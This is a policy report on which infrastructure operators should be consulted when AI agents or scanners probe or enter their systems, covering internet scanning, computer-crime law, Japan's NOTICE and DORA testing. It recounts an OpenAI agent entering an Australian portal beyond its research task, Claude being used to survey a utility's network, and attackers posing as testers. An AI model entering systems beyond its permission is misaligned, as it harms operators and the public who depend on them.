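# Which infrastructure operators should have a say when AI systems probe or act on their systems

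## Who is affected, and what having a say can mean

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line. Security firms, researchers, AI companies and criminals use agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. Many of those systems belong to people and organizations that never agreed to the search, including utilities, private companies and volunteers who maintain shared software. Some of them run critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services such as power, water, hospitals and payments.

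Suppose someone tells an AI agent to find weaknesses in the software of a town's water utility. The agent could read code that is already public, send messages to the utility's machines to see which ones respond, log in with a guessed password, and, once inside, change a setting. The utility would probably feel differently about each of these actions, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Degrees of contact

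If the utility's control software contains open-source parts, the agent can download a copy of them and study the code without touching the utility's systems. The first outsider affected is likely to be the maintainer, the person, often unpaid, who looks after a piece of open-source software and decides what changes go into it. The maintainer has to deal with whatever the agent reports.

An affected operator is a person or organisation that runs a system which someone else's AI agent probes, enters or acts on. Probing starts when the agent sends the system a message to learn something about it, without logging in. Entering means gaining access to what the operator has not opened to the public, whether with a guessed password or through a flaw that makes a password unnecessary. Acting means changing something, such as a file, a user account or the speed of a pump.

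An AI system that acts on a waterworks' computers can have physical effects. Most plants rely on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), testimony to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office, these computers can switch pumps on and off, add chemicals and adjust water pressure. After an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, workers had to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand.

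An AI agent can go from probing a system to acting on it in one step. In October 2024, researchers at Censys, a company that scans the internet, found nearly 400 control screens of US water facilities online. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that 40 of them gave full control to anyone with a browser, without a password. An agent that loads such a screen is still only probing, but its next click could start a pump. It could do this without any bad intention, since trying a button is an ordinary way to find out what it does.

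Releasing a model is a separate matter, because the company that releases it never contacts the utility, though people who use the model may. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes a January 2026 intrusion at a utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown attacker who was already inside the office network used Anthropic's model Claude to survey it. Claude identified a server linked to the plant's control systems, read the vendor's documentation and tried lists of passwords, without success. Dragos concluded that the AI models made the attack faster but did not introduce a new kind of attack. A rule about asking the utility first would not have bound the attacker. To have any influence, the utility would have needed a say earlier, when AI companies decided what to release and with which safeguards.

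### Five forms of a say

Having a say can range from getting an email after the event to holding a veto. Notice after the event doesn't delay the party running the agent, but that party has to keep records of what the agent did, search them and find someone to notify. The operator learns of a weakness and can check for damage, but can't prevent what has already happened. How useful the notice is depends largely on how quickly it is sent and who reads it.

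In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the entry by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI wrote to the agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. The email sat for nearly 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. The notice was still of some use, as the agency's staff confirmed the flaw within five days and had already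 begun to harden the system.

Advance notice gives the operator time to make a backup, put staff on duty and learn to tell the agent's traffic from an attack, but no power to refuse. The main difficulty for the party running the agent is that it must know the target in advance, while agents choose their steps as they go. The OpenAI agent turned to Services Australia only after it had tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. To warn Services Australia the day before, someone at OpenAI would have had to foresee that. A duty to give advance notice therefore also requires confining the agent to a list of targets. Advance notice also spoils any test of whether the operator's staff can detect an intruder.

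Consultation is a duty to hear affected parties and answer them before deciding, but it gives them no veto. The party running the agent has to commit time and staff and give up some secrecy, since nobody can comment on a plan they have not seen. Operators can then supply facts that an outsider lacks, for example that a certain controller tends to freeze when it receives unexpected messages, or that one pump feeds a hospital. It is less clear whether operators would be able to take part. GAO reports that ageing control systems often do not work with modern security measures and that smaller utilities may be unable to afford upgrades. The plants with the most information to contribute probably have no staff free to write a reply.

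Under an opt-out, activity goes ahead unless the affected operator asks for exclusion. The party running the agent has to publish a way to ask, keep a list of exclusions and honour it, and it loses what it would have learned from the excluded systems. The operator can stop the activity, but only if it knows about it and knows whom to ask. A utility that does not realise its control screen is on the internet, for example, is unlikely to ask for exclusion.

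An opt-in reverses the default, so nothing happens until the affected operator agrees. This is the strongest form of having a say, because even an operator that never responds is protected. The drawback is low coverage. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, offers water utilities free scans for weaknesses if they enrol. As of July 2023, WaterISAC, the sector's body for sharing security information, counted 165 enrolled utilities out of approximately 168,000 water systems, or about one in a thousand. The figure is old, and the others did not necessarily refuse. Many may never have heard of the offer, and a busy plant manager can leave a form unsigned without having any view on it. Still, Censys, which searched without asking any operators, found more than twice as many exposed control screens as CISA had utilities enrolled.

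### Who might speak

So far, this report has used "the operator" to mean everyone affected, which is too simple. The people who run the plant know what its machines do and are responsible for the water. The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. GAO found that these systems struggle with staff shortages and that complying with clean water rules competes with security for the same money.

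The vendor of the equipment can sometimes do more than any single plant to secure exposed systems. All the control screens that Censys found ran the same vendor's software. Censys took its findings to that vendor and to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator for water; IT Brew (2025) reports that the researchers turned to the agency after a "tepid response". Within nine days 24% of the systems were secure, and a few weeks later 58% were. By May 2025 fewer than 6% were still online and open to outsiders to view or control. Some owners might have closed their screens anyway, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the notice, but the speed of the first weeks suggests that it reached people who could act. Such people may work outside the utility. In their advice on exposed control screens, EPA and CISA (2024) tell water systems that they may have to ask their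 system integrators, the contractors who put control systems together, to make the changes.

A software maintainer can fix a flaw for everyone who uses the code, but usually has no list of those users. People who find software flaws commonly follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software's owner privately and publishing the flaw only after a fix or a set time. This lets the maintainer or vendor respond before the flaw is public. A waterworks that runs the code may learn of the flaw only when everyone else does, including people who want to exploit it.

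Another party is the company whose network or computers carry the system. Censys research in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* found that over 80% of the hosts with exposed control screens were on wireless networks such as those of Verizon and AT&T. Someone who finds such a screen sees an address that belongs to the phone company, and may have to work out the utility's name from other clues. The network provider knows its customer and can pass on a message, but it doesn't know what the utility's pump does and would be an odd party to give permission for testing it.

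A regulator or trade body could give proxy consent, which is permission given on behalf of others. The EPA already does something close to this. IT Brew reports that Censys scans water systems' internet-connected devices nationwide under a contract with the agency. EPA (2026) says the agency proactively identified weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked on fixes for them. Asking one agency is far easier than asking 170,000 utilities, but the EPA has less standing to answer for them than it seems to. It told GAO that wastewater systems and certain drinking water systems have no duty to assess their cybersecurity risks, and that federal water law gives it little power to change that. It would be strange if an agency that cannot make a small utility examine its own risks could accept new ones on the utility's behalf.

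Customers have the most at stake, but they are the least likely to be consulted. A water utility's customers include households, hospitals, and power stations, which need water for steam and cooling. Their interests may differ from the utility's. It might prefer that nobody find a flaw it can't afford to repair, while the people who drink the water would rather somebody friendly found it before an attacker did. Anyone who gives only the operator a say is assuming that it represents its customers.

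### Permission between two parties

AI companies mostly treat permission as a matter between themselves and the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids anyone who submits inputs to the company's products from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". Professionals who need more freedom can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the safeguards after checking the applicant. A company's in-house red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for offensive tests of systems such as power grids. OpenAI limits Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity tools, to systems that users own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test, and makes users responsible for staying within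 that scope.

This is formally an opt-in, the strongest protection an operator could ask for, but it relies on the user to report that the operator has agreed, and users can lie. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank recalls how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations in 2025 by passing the operation off as legitimate security testing. Even honest users need permission only from the system's owner, so the vendor, the maintainer, the network provider and the customers have no say. Sometimes the AI company is itself the user. OpenAI's researchers were running the agent that entered the Australian portal, and AI companies' staff were running the models that entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

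Ewbank's remedies show how easily operators are overlooked even when infrastructure is the subject. She proposes mandatory security requirements for AI agents in critical infrastructure and compulsory risk assessments by operators. Both concern agents that operators themselves adopt. That is a real problem, but it differs from the problem of an outsider's agent trying to get through an operator's login page.

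The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, takes outsiders into account. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies three parties: the principal who gives the task, the agent who performs it, and the third party the agent deals with. The paper explains that if principals could keep the gains and disown the harms, third parties would be unwilling to deal with agents at all. That reasoning fits a shop that receives an order from an agent, but it fits a waterworks badly because the waterworks never chose to deal with the agent and cannot protect itself by declining to.

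Economists would call the harm to the waterworks an externality because it falls on people outside the arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the usual remedies, liability after the harm and regulation before it, and describes two features of agents that make these remedies harder to apply. An agent's mistake can have several joint causes, including the page it read, the model, and whoever gave it authority to act, so blame is hard to trace. The agent may also repeat the mistake until someone stops it, where a clerk would have made it once. Both features make it more valuable to hear from the affected party early, since compensation may come late or not at all.

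Some evidence suggests that people who build and describe AI agents notice the effects on outsiders but give those outsiders no way to respond. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly showed how a person could challenge an agent's action, and it was general work on contestable AI that was not based on a running agent. The sample was deliberately rich in technical detail, a single coder did the main classification, and companies may have unpublished complaint procedures. Even so, the gap is wide, and it is consistent with the paper's observation that the person who grants permission is often not the one who needs a remedy.

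The question is which of these parties should be told about an agent's work, which should get an answer before it starts, and which should be able to stop it, for each degree of contact and for the release of a model. Operators who never asked for attention may have the weaknesses that most need finding, and attackers will not wait for anyone's consent. Yet the operator and its customers bear the damage when an agent goes wrong, though neither chose to run it. The timing is also open, since parties could have their say when a company releases a model, when someone picks a target, when the agent reaches a password, or only after the work is over.

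## Internet-wide scanning and the right to opt out

Researchers and security companies were probing strangers' machines with internet-wide scans long before AI agents could. These scans send a probe to every public address to see which machines answer. The people who run them almost never ask the owners first, but they have settled on letting owners opt out and following a few rules of courtesy. There are now enough records to judge how well these practices work.

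### One probe per address

Two surveys of the whole internet, in 2008 and 2010, took about three months each. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free tool that scans the public addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, in about 44 minutes from one ordinary server with a fast office connection. The tool sends roughly 1.4 million probes a second, and about 3.7 billion of IPv4's 4.3 billion possible addresses are public.

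ZMap is fast because it keeps almost no records. A conventional scanner records each address it has tried, waits for an answer and tries again if none comes. ZMap sends each address one small request to open a connection and moves on. Most addresses send nothing back. Machines that reply either refuse the connection because they don't offer the service, or accept it, in which case the scanner's computer breaks it off. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that a single request finds about 98% of the machines that would answer.

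The tool also has to visit addresses in a random order, so that no network gets all its probes at once, without storing a list of billions of addresses. To order the IPv4 addresses, ZMap uses a prime number slightly larger than the number of addresses (2³² + 15). It starts from a random number and repeatedly multiplies by a suitable fixed number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime. With the prime 7 and the multiplier 3, this gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which covers every number from 1 to 6 once, in no obvious order. The program only has to store the multiplier, the first address and the current one.

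The load on any one network is small. A network of 65,536 addresses, scanned in 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), receives about 24 probes a second, or about 1,000 bytes a second at 40 bytes per probe. A small utility with 256 addresses would receive one probe every ten or eleven seconds over the same 45 minutes.

These figures are for one scan, and many organisations now scan all the time. *Darknet Grows Darker*, by Kasama, Mori and colleagues, reports the traffic reaching about 300,000 unused addresses monitored by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. In 2023 these addresses received between one and two billion connection requests a day, or roughly 3,300 to 6,700 each. If traffic is spread evenly, a network of 65,536 addresses gets 2,500 to 5,000 probes a second, at least a hundred times the load of a single ZMap scan. The paper attributes about 64% of the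 year's packets to surveys, and most of the rest presumably came from malware. Censys alone sent 45.6 billion packets, about 400 per address per day.

Even 5,000 probes a second take up little bandwidth. The larger burden is staff time, because probes fill logs and set off alarms that someone may have to investigate. Probes could also do damage. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledged a small chance that any contact with a remote system causes operational problems, and some industrial controllers are fragile.

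### Why nobody asks first

Durumeric and colleagues judged it impossible to ask permission from so many owners. They also pointed out that internet addresses have no equivalent of robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell search engines what to skip. They argued that anyone scanning the internet could at most minimise harm and let recipients refuse further probes.

Researchers still reason this way. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 members of one European research group. One who had scanned the whole internet said he would have had to contact 60,000 network administrators, which would have taken "a few years". That seems about right for someone working by hand. If finding an address, writing to the administrator and reading the answer took ten minutes, the whole task would take 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time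 work.

Asking every administrator for permission is no longer really impossible, because much of the work is easy to automate. A script can send 60,000 emails in an afternoon. If one administrator in ten replied and each reply took 15 minutes to deal with, the total would be 1,500 hours, but an AI agent could handle many of the replies. The harder problem is the 54,000 administrators who would not answer. An opt-in rule would exclude their systems, and with them most of the internet, from the scan, while under an opt-out rule the email would serve only as advance notice.

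Asking operators for permission also takes up their time. *Darknet Grows Darker* counts 79 identifiable organisations running surveys in 2023. If each of them emailed all 60,000 administrators to ask whether they would accept a 40-byte packet, and each email took five minutes to consider, every administrator would lose about six and a half hours and the whole group nearly 400,000 hours, which seems a lot for such a small request.

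Even if all 60,000 administrators agreed, they would mostly be consenting on behalf of others. They run whole networks, such as a phone company's, and the waterworks is just one of their customers. Pauley and McDaniel point out in *Understanding the Ethical Frameworks of Internet Measurement Studies* that researchers often can't identify everyone involved. The paper is mainly about people whose traffic a study collects, but the owners of probed machines are similarly hard to identify.

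Advance notice of a scan can work where everyone shares a channel, as on dn42, a small volunteer-run network. According to dn42's *Network / Port scans*, the custom there is to announce a scan on the mailing list and offer an opt-out, but the public internet has no such list.

That leaves implied consent, the idea that someone who connects a machine to the internet accepts some probing. *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, Knodel and Grover, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to say how much probing that covers. It is a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, a research body that works alongside the group that writes the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and its January 2026 text was due to expire in July. It draws on the Menlo Report, an ethics code for computing research, and recommends informed consent first, then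 proxy consent, and implied consent only where neither is practical.

Learmonth and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know which version of an encryption protocol popular websites support. They argue that someone who runs such a site would expect to be included in surveys like this, but not to receive a flood of connections that slows the site down. They suggest imagining how people would respond if asked and, where practical, asking a sample. The second suggestion seems much better, because researchers are not well placed to imagine the reactions of a waterworks manager, and a few hundred emails would give them some evidence.

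### What silence means

The 2013 paper proposed seven practices for anyone who scans. They should coordinate with their own network administrators, check that the scan won't overwhelm the local network, signal at the source addresses that the scan is benign, explain its purpose and scope, offer a simple way to opt out, scan no more than the research requires, and spread the traffic out where they can. At the University of Michigan, where ZMap's creators worked, each scanning machine had a name that identified it as part of a research project and hosted a web page with a contact address.

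A later technical document, RFC 9511, lets the sender of a probe attach a link to a description, so that whoever receives the packet can find out what it is for and whom to contact. Learmonth and colleagues recommend this unless it would defeat the purpose of the study, as it might in research on censorship. An attacker can attach a link too, so it does not prove that a probe is benign. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes a list of research scanners, says it decides that a scan is benign by taking "people's word for it."

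In the first year the Michigan team ran about 200 scans and received 145 email responses. Most of the writers warned that the university might have an infected machine or asked politely to be left out. Fifteen threatened legal action or an attack, and in two cases the team received retaliatory floods of traffic. The team excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals, which covered 3.75 million addresses, or 0.11% of all public addresses. A year later, *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) reported 208 exclusion requests, covering 0.15% of public addresses.

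There is some evidence that the other 99.85% didn't mind, but it covers only people who noticed the scans. About 6,600 people visited the team's web page, and only around one in thirty complained. Some visitors were probably just curious, but many must have been administrators who looked into the traffic and chose not to complain.

Most operators seem never to have noticed the scans. More than half of the organisations that blocked Michigan's probes did so only after a year of daily scans, and the team suspected that these organisations had found the probes in their logs while fixing something else. Four opt-out requests came from Africa and Asia combined. Other operators may notice but see no point in objecting. John (2022), writing on a network operators' mailing list about unwanted connection attempts in general, said best practice was to cope as best you can and called the idea of stopping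 the culprits "rather quaint".

The low number of opt-out requests is decent evidence that operators tolerate a single harmless probe when they know about it, but little evidence about operators who don't know. A small water utility with no security staff probably wouldn't know.

The requests also came from parties of very different sizes. In the 2014 count, 39 individuals removed a total of 102 addresses, while six internet providers removed 1.8 million. *The Closed Resolver Project* (2020) sent up to two probes to each address, one with a forged sender, and excluded 29.4 million addresses after nine requests. A large provider can thus opt out on behalf of millions of customers, some of whom might have wanted a researcher to find their exposed machines.

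Scanners lose fairly little data by honouring opt-out requests, though more than the 0.15% figure suggests. Durumeric and colleagues had previously found secure websites at 28% of the excluded addresses, compared with about 1% of addresses in general. The networks that opted out were unusually busy, so a study of websites loses more by leaving them out than a study of empty address space would.

Ten years after ZMap's release, universities are no longer its main users. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) attributes 35% of IPv4 scan packets of the most common type to the tool in early 2024. None of the hundred networks that sent the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university. Most of the traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, and some from criminals who had built ZMap into malware.

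The retrospective still recommends the 2013 practices for most research but does not treat them as requirements. It says that some scans are better done without identification, and that an opt-out can spoil a study, such as one that tracks a particular attacker. It also advises researchers to try a new scan on their own machines first and check how it will look in other people's logs, because some harmless probes show up as failed login attempts.

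ZMap used to put the same number, 54321, in a field of every packet, which let operators recognise its traffic. In early 2024 the developers made the number random by default. Scanners that give a name and a web page are as easy to identify as before, but scans by careless or secretive users no longer carry any identifying mark automatically. In January 2026 Learmonth and colleagues still cited the fixed number as an example of transparency.

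### Trying to opt out

An opt-out is only useful if it works in practice. In *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) used traffic to unused addresses to identify 46 organisations that run scans. Nearly 70% of the scanners that appeared to be doing surveys did not disclose who ran them. About half of those that could be identified had no effective way to opt out. Only seven organisations verified that an opt-out request came from a legitimate administrator. For an earlier version of the study, *Can't Stop The Scan* (2023), the same four researchers planned to send each organisation a real opt-out request and record the result.

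If the two percentages count scanners the same way, only about 15% of apparent survey scanners offered a working opt-out (half of the 30% that could be identified). That is a poor result for the main protection operators are supposed to have.

The other 85% may not have been acting in bad faith. The researchers inferred from traffic which scanners were doing surveys, and they may have misclassified some. A company can also lose an email, or exclude an address on some of its machines and forget the others. We also can't tell from these figures how many operators want to opt out, or whether the unwanted probes did harm. The researchers, though, work at a national institute with equipment that shows whether probes have stopped, while a utility that sends the same email may never find out whether anyone acted on it.

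A false opt-out request can do damage because several governments use scan data to warn organisations about exposed systems. An attacker who found a weak control screen could ask scanners to skip its address, and the people who might have warned the owner would stop seeing it. Durumeric and colleagues found that they needed to check who was making requests. Microsoft, which runs its own scans, asks for information that helps it verify that the sender owns the addresses.

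Checks like these are hardest on small operators. A utility whose control screen is on a phone company's network does not own its address and may have to ask the company to request an exclusion on its behalf. The company may not do so, and if it does, it might well exclude a whole address range, which would remove thousands of other customers from the scan.

Opt-outs also expire, because addresses change hands. The Michigan team's successors let opt-outs lapse after one to two years and report that most people never ask again. This could mean the address has a new owner, nobody cares any more, or nobody noticed the probes had resumed. The Internet Census Group, another scanner, requires renewal every six months. If all 79 named organisations required this, an operator would have to send 158 emails a year to stay out. It would still get probes from the unnamed scanners, which according to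 *Darknet Grows Darker* sent about as many packets as the named ones.

A standard "do not scan" signal would save most of this work. In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues suggested that machines answer unwanted probes with an unusual combination of flags, but according to dn42's page on scans, there is still no standard. Attackers would ignore the signal, and some might take it as a hint that the owner has something to hide.

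Operators can also block a scanner without asking it to stop. Microsoft lists its scanning addresses for this purpose. But operators need to know which addresses to block, and whoever runs the scanner decides how easy they are to find. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) describes scanners that use the NTP Pool, a set of servers that tell computers the correct time. IPv6, the newer address system, has too many addresses to try them all, so these scanners run time servers and probe the computers that request the time from them. The researchers emailed the operator of the largest group, which had eight time servers and more than 3,000 scanning addresses. Many of the scanning addresses had no name in the internet's directory, and none had a web page with an opt-out. After the email, the operator gave names to most of them. The time servers remained unnamed, and anyone who wanted to opt out still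 had to work out the operator's website from the name of a scanning machine. The operator seems to have been willing to improve, but made these limited changes only after researchers with detection equipment contacted it.

### The Carna botnet

In 2012 an anonymous group carried out an "Internet Census" using hijacked devices. As Durumeric and colleagues recount, the group's software logged in to thousands of devices that still had their default passwords, then used them to look for more such devices and to scan the internet. The group called this network the Carna botnet. It ran for about three months, covered more than 600 ports (numbered entry points for different services), and could reportedly scan the whole internet on one port in about an hour.

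ZMap works at about the same speed as the Carna census, and both projects produced a map of the internet. But the Carna group entered other people's devices and ran its own software on them. Durumeric and colleagues call the census illegal, and *Darknet Grows Darker* lists Carna among the malware that infects such devices. An owner who left a default password unchanged had perhaps been careless, but had not agreed to let strangers use the device. An opt-out would not have helped much, because owners could object only after their devices had been broken into.

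The case suggests a limit to implied consent. Connecting a machine to the internet may imply consent to receive a message that any stranger could send, but it does not imply consent to a login, even if the password is easy to guess and the resulting data is useful.

### When the scanner reads the replies

ZMap sends every machine the same probe, so its users can describe it on a web page, test it on their own machines and work out the load in advance. The 2024 retrospective explains that ZMap can only find potential services, and that researchers use other tools for follow-up scans that exchange a few messages with each machine. A programmer writes those messages beforehand, but an AI agent can choose its next message based on the last reply. It's possible that nobody knows what the agent's tenth message will be until it is sent.

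An agent can also put more load on a single machine than a scan does. If it queries one control screen once a second for 45 minutes, it sends 2,700 messages, where ZMap would have sent one. The total traffic may be lower than in an internet-wide scan, but the agent concentrates it on the machines that look most interesting, which are likely to include the badly protected ones.

Labels would still help. A link like the one RFC 9511 describes could identify the company running the agent and give a phone number, even if it could not describe what the agent will do next. Learmonth and colleagues do not discuss AI agents, and their exception for studies that a label would spoil could prove wide. An AI company testing whether its agent can avoid detection could claim this exception, even though the operator has a strong interest in knowing about such a test.

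An emailed opt-out is too slow for an AI agent. It works for a weekly survey because the scanner can drop the address before the next round. An agent may finish its work on a utility's systems within the hour, and an operator who emailed the next morning could only complain. Operators would need a way to stop the agent while it is running.

Agents have an advantage over ZMap here because they can read notices. A login page that says "No automated testing, call this number first" makes no difference to ZMap, but a developer could instruct an agent to stop when it sees one. Relying on this alone would be unwise, because agents can miss instructions and a hostile page could contain text designed to mislead them. It is safer to enforce a list of excluded addresses and a request rate limit in the network equipment that carries the agent's traffic, where they apply whatever the agent does.

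Implied consent probably covers an agent's first probe, and perhaps a short scripted follow-up. It is much harder to argue that it covers a series of messages that the agent improvises to see how a particular machine reacts. By that stage, the agent may have narrowed billions of addresses down to a few hundred, so there are no longer too many owners to ask. If tracing an owner through a phone company takes an hour, one person would need about ten weeks to contact the owners of the nearly 400 control screens that Censys found.

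## What the law requires before touching someone else's system

Internet-wide scanners can operate without asking permission partly because computer crime laws mostly concern entry. Entering someone else's computer without authorisation is an offence by default. But the operator isn't always the one who gives authorisation, and sometimes two parties claim the right to give it.

### The default rule

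The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, explains that the Act also covers damage, fraud, extortion and trafficking in passwords, and that victims can sue. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Anyone who isn't entitled to control access needs the consent of somebody who is. Under either law, guessing a weak password can be a crime even if the intruder does no damage.

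An agent that downloads open-source code to study it needs no further permission, because the licence already allows this. The law on probing is less clear. In 2000 a federal court in Georgia ruled on the case of a contractor who had scanned a county network connected to an emergency call centre. State investigators had arrested him, but the court found that the scan had caused no damage under the CFAA because it had not impaired the network. British law is worded broadly enough that a probe sent to prepare a break-in could be an offence, though one sent for a survey probably would not be.

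Public web pages are also mostly outside the American statute. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts that the Supreme Court, in *Van Buren*, warned against reading the statute to make every breach of a website's terms a crime. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then sided with hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, because the public sections of websites "lack limitations on access".

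An agent that loads one of the water utilities' control screens without needing a password has not got past any barrier, so a US prosecutor might struggle to show that the access was unauthorised. Stopping a pump is easier to classify, because the CFAA separately forbids sending a command that intentionally causes damage. But a developer whose agent presses a button to find out what it does has not intended any damage, though in Britain recklessness can be enough for an offence.

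Intent is the main difficulty in applying these laws to agents. Someone who tells an agent to break into a utility is probably as guilty as someone who breaks in with any other tool. If the instructions were vague, Alston & Bird expects courts to ask whether the break-in was foreseeable, and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. If nobody could have anticipated the break-in, criminal intent is hard to prove. As of July 2026, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the CFAA for an agent's autonomous hacking.

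So even when an operator has a clear legal right to keep people out, an agent can get in without anyone having committed a crime. This should happen less often as incidents accumulate, because a company that knows its agents have broken into one system will struggle to claim that the next break-in was unforeseeable. The operator may also be able to sue, and California now bars defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

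### How operators give permission

An operator that wants its systems tested normally signs a contract with the testers. Its written scope lists the systems they may attack, the dates, the methods they must avoid and whom to call if something breaks. A waterworks might allow attacks on its billing system and a spare controller, but not on the controllers that run its pumps.

Permission to test a system has to come from someone with the authority to give it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test several courthouses, including by breaking in at night. The Dallas County sheriff arrested two of the testers at the county courthouse, although they carried a letter of authorisation. He argued that the building belonged to the county and that the state had no power to authorise the break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2020, and in January 2026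 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000. An AI agent testing a utility could easily run into the same problem, because a cloud company may own the servers and a contractor may manage the controllers.

Operators can also give everyone permission at once by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy lists the systems that strangers may test and the methods they may use, and it usually includes a promise not to sue anyone who follows it. CISA has required US federal civilian agencies to publish one since 2020. Operators can opt in this way without negotiating with each tester, and an AI agent could read the policy before starting. However, a utility with nobody to handle vulnerability reports has little reason to invite them.

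Many researchers test systems without signed or published permission from the operator. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must design the work to avoid harming individuals or the public. The results must be used mainly to improve the security of that type of product or service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from owners does not qualify.

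The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a state from prosecuting or an operator from suing, and the department can withdraw it. It doesn't require the researcher to contact the operator first, although its condition about avoiding harm may have a similar effect. It would be hard to argue that an unannounced test on a running treatment plant was designed to avoid harm, but testing a second-hand controller in a workshop would meet the condition.

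The policy doesn't suit AI agents well. A researcher who can't predict an agent's next step will have trouble showing that the work was designed to be harmless, unless something outside the agent limits what it can do. The policy also wouldn't cover an agent like the one that entered the Australian statistics portal, even if the portal had been American, because the agent was looking for medical spending data, not security flaws. Britain's 1990 Act has no defence for security research, though the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one.

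### Japan's NOTICE programme

Japan has gone much further by letting a public body log in to strangers' devices. In 2018 its parliament amended the law governing the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology to exempt the institute's tests for weak passwords from the ban on unauthorised access for about five years. The programme, NOTICE, started in February 2019. Malware had been spreading through cameras and routers that still had default passwords, and Tokyo was due to host the Olympics the following year.

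The institute probes Japanese IP addresses to find devices that offer a login. It then tries common username and password combinations, initially about 100, including some used by earlier malware. If one works, the institute passes the address and the time to the internet provider, which looks up the customer and sends a warning with advice on fixing the problem. The institute doesn't need to learn the customer's name.

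Unlike the group behind the Carna botnet, the institute was supposed to stop once it knew the password worked. It publicised the programme in advance and listed the addresses its probes would come from, so an attentive owner could block them. But nobody asked the owners for consent, and most had probably never heard of the programme.

Internet providers did have a choice about joining the survey, so whether the institute tested someone's camera depended on which provider they used. When the institute published its first results in June 2019, 33 providers had joined, and the survey covered their roughly 90 million addresses, out of about 200 million in Japan. Between 31,000 and 42,000 devices offered a login, and the institute got into 147 of them, fewer than one in 200.

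The low number could mean that passwords were better than the government had feared, or that the list of guesses was too short. In 2020 the institute extended its list to about 600 combinations, and it later sent many more warnings. The benefit of these warnings is hard to judge, because a count of them doesn't show how many owners changed their passwords.

The plan caused an outcry in Japan when it became widely known in January 2019. Critics objected that the government would be breaking into its own citizens' devices, including cameras inside homes, and that this threatened the constitutional protection of private communications. Others said that a security alert to the whole population would achieve the same thing without logging in to anyone's device. This objection seems weak judging by ordinary experience, since people routinely ignore general advice about passwords, and a letter about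 their own device is harder to dismiss.

The worry about precedent has proved better founded. The exemption was due to expire in March 2024, but parliament amended the law again in 2023 and the programme continued with a broader remit, which includes looking for devices with vulnerable software or existing infections. The extension may well be sensible, but owners who put up with a temporary password check got a lasting programme that does more.

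### Live attack tests of European banks

The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an article of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires financial firms that regulators select to arrange threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years. The testers imitate the methods of real attackers on the live systems that support the firms' critical or important functions.

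A selected bank can't refuse the test, but it decides which functions to include, subject to the authority's approval, and hires the testers. The most important banks must use outside firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which adds the detailed standards, requires the authority to follow each stage and approve the choices that most affect the test's risks or usefulness. The authority's test managers should be able to challenge the testers' proposals and, where possible, should not take part in the bank's ordinary supervision during the test.

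The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and almost nobody in the bank knows about it. A small control team of senior staff with access to the board manages the test. The staff who defend the bank's systems are not supposed to know, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. The control team can tell someone else only for a strong reason and with the test managers' agreement, for example when a defender has spotted the testers. Afterwards, the defenders and testers review the attack together.

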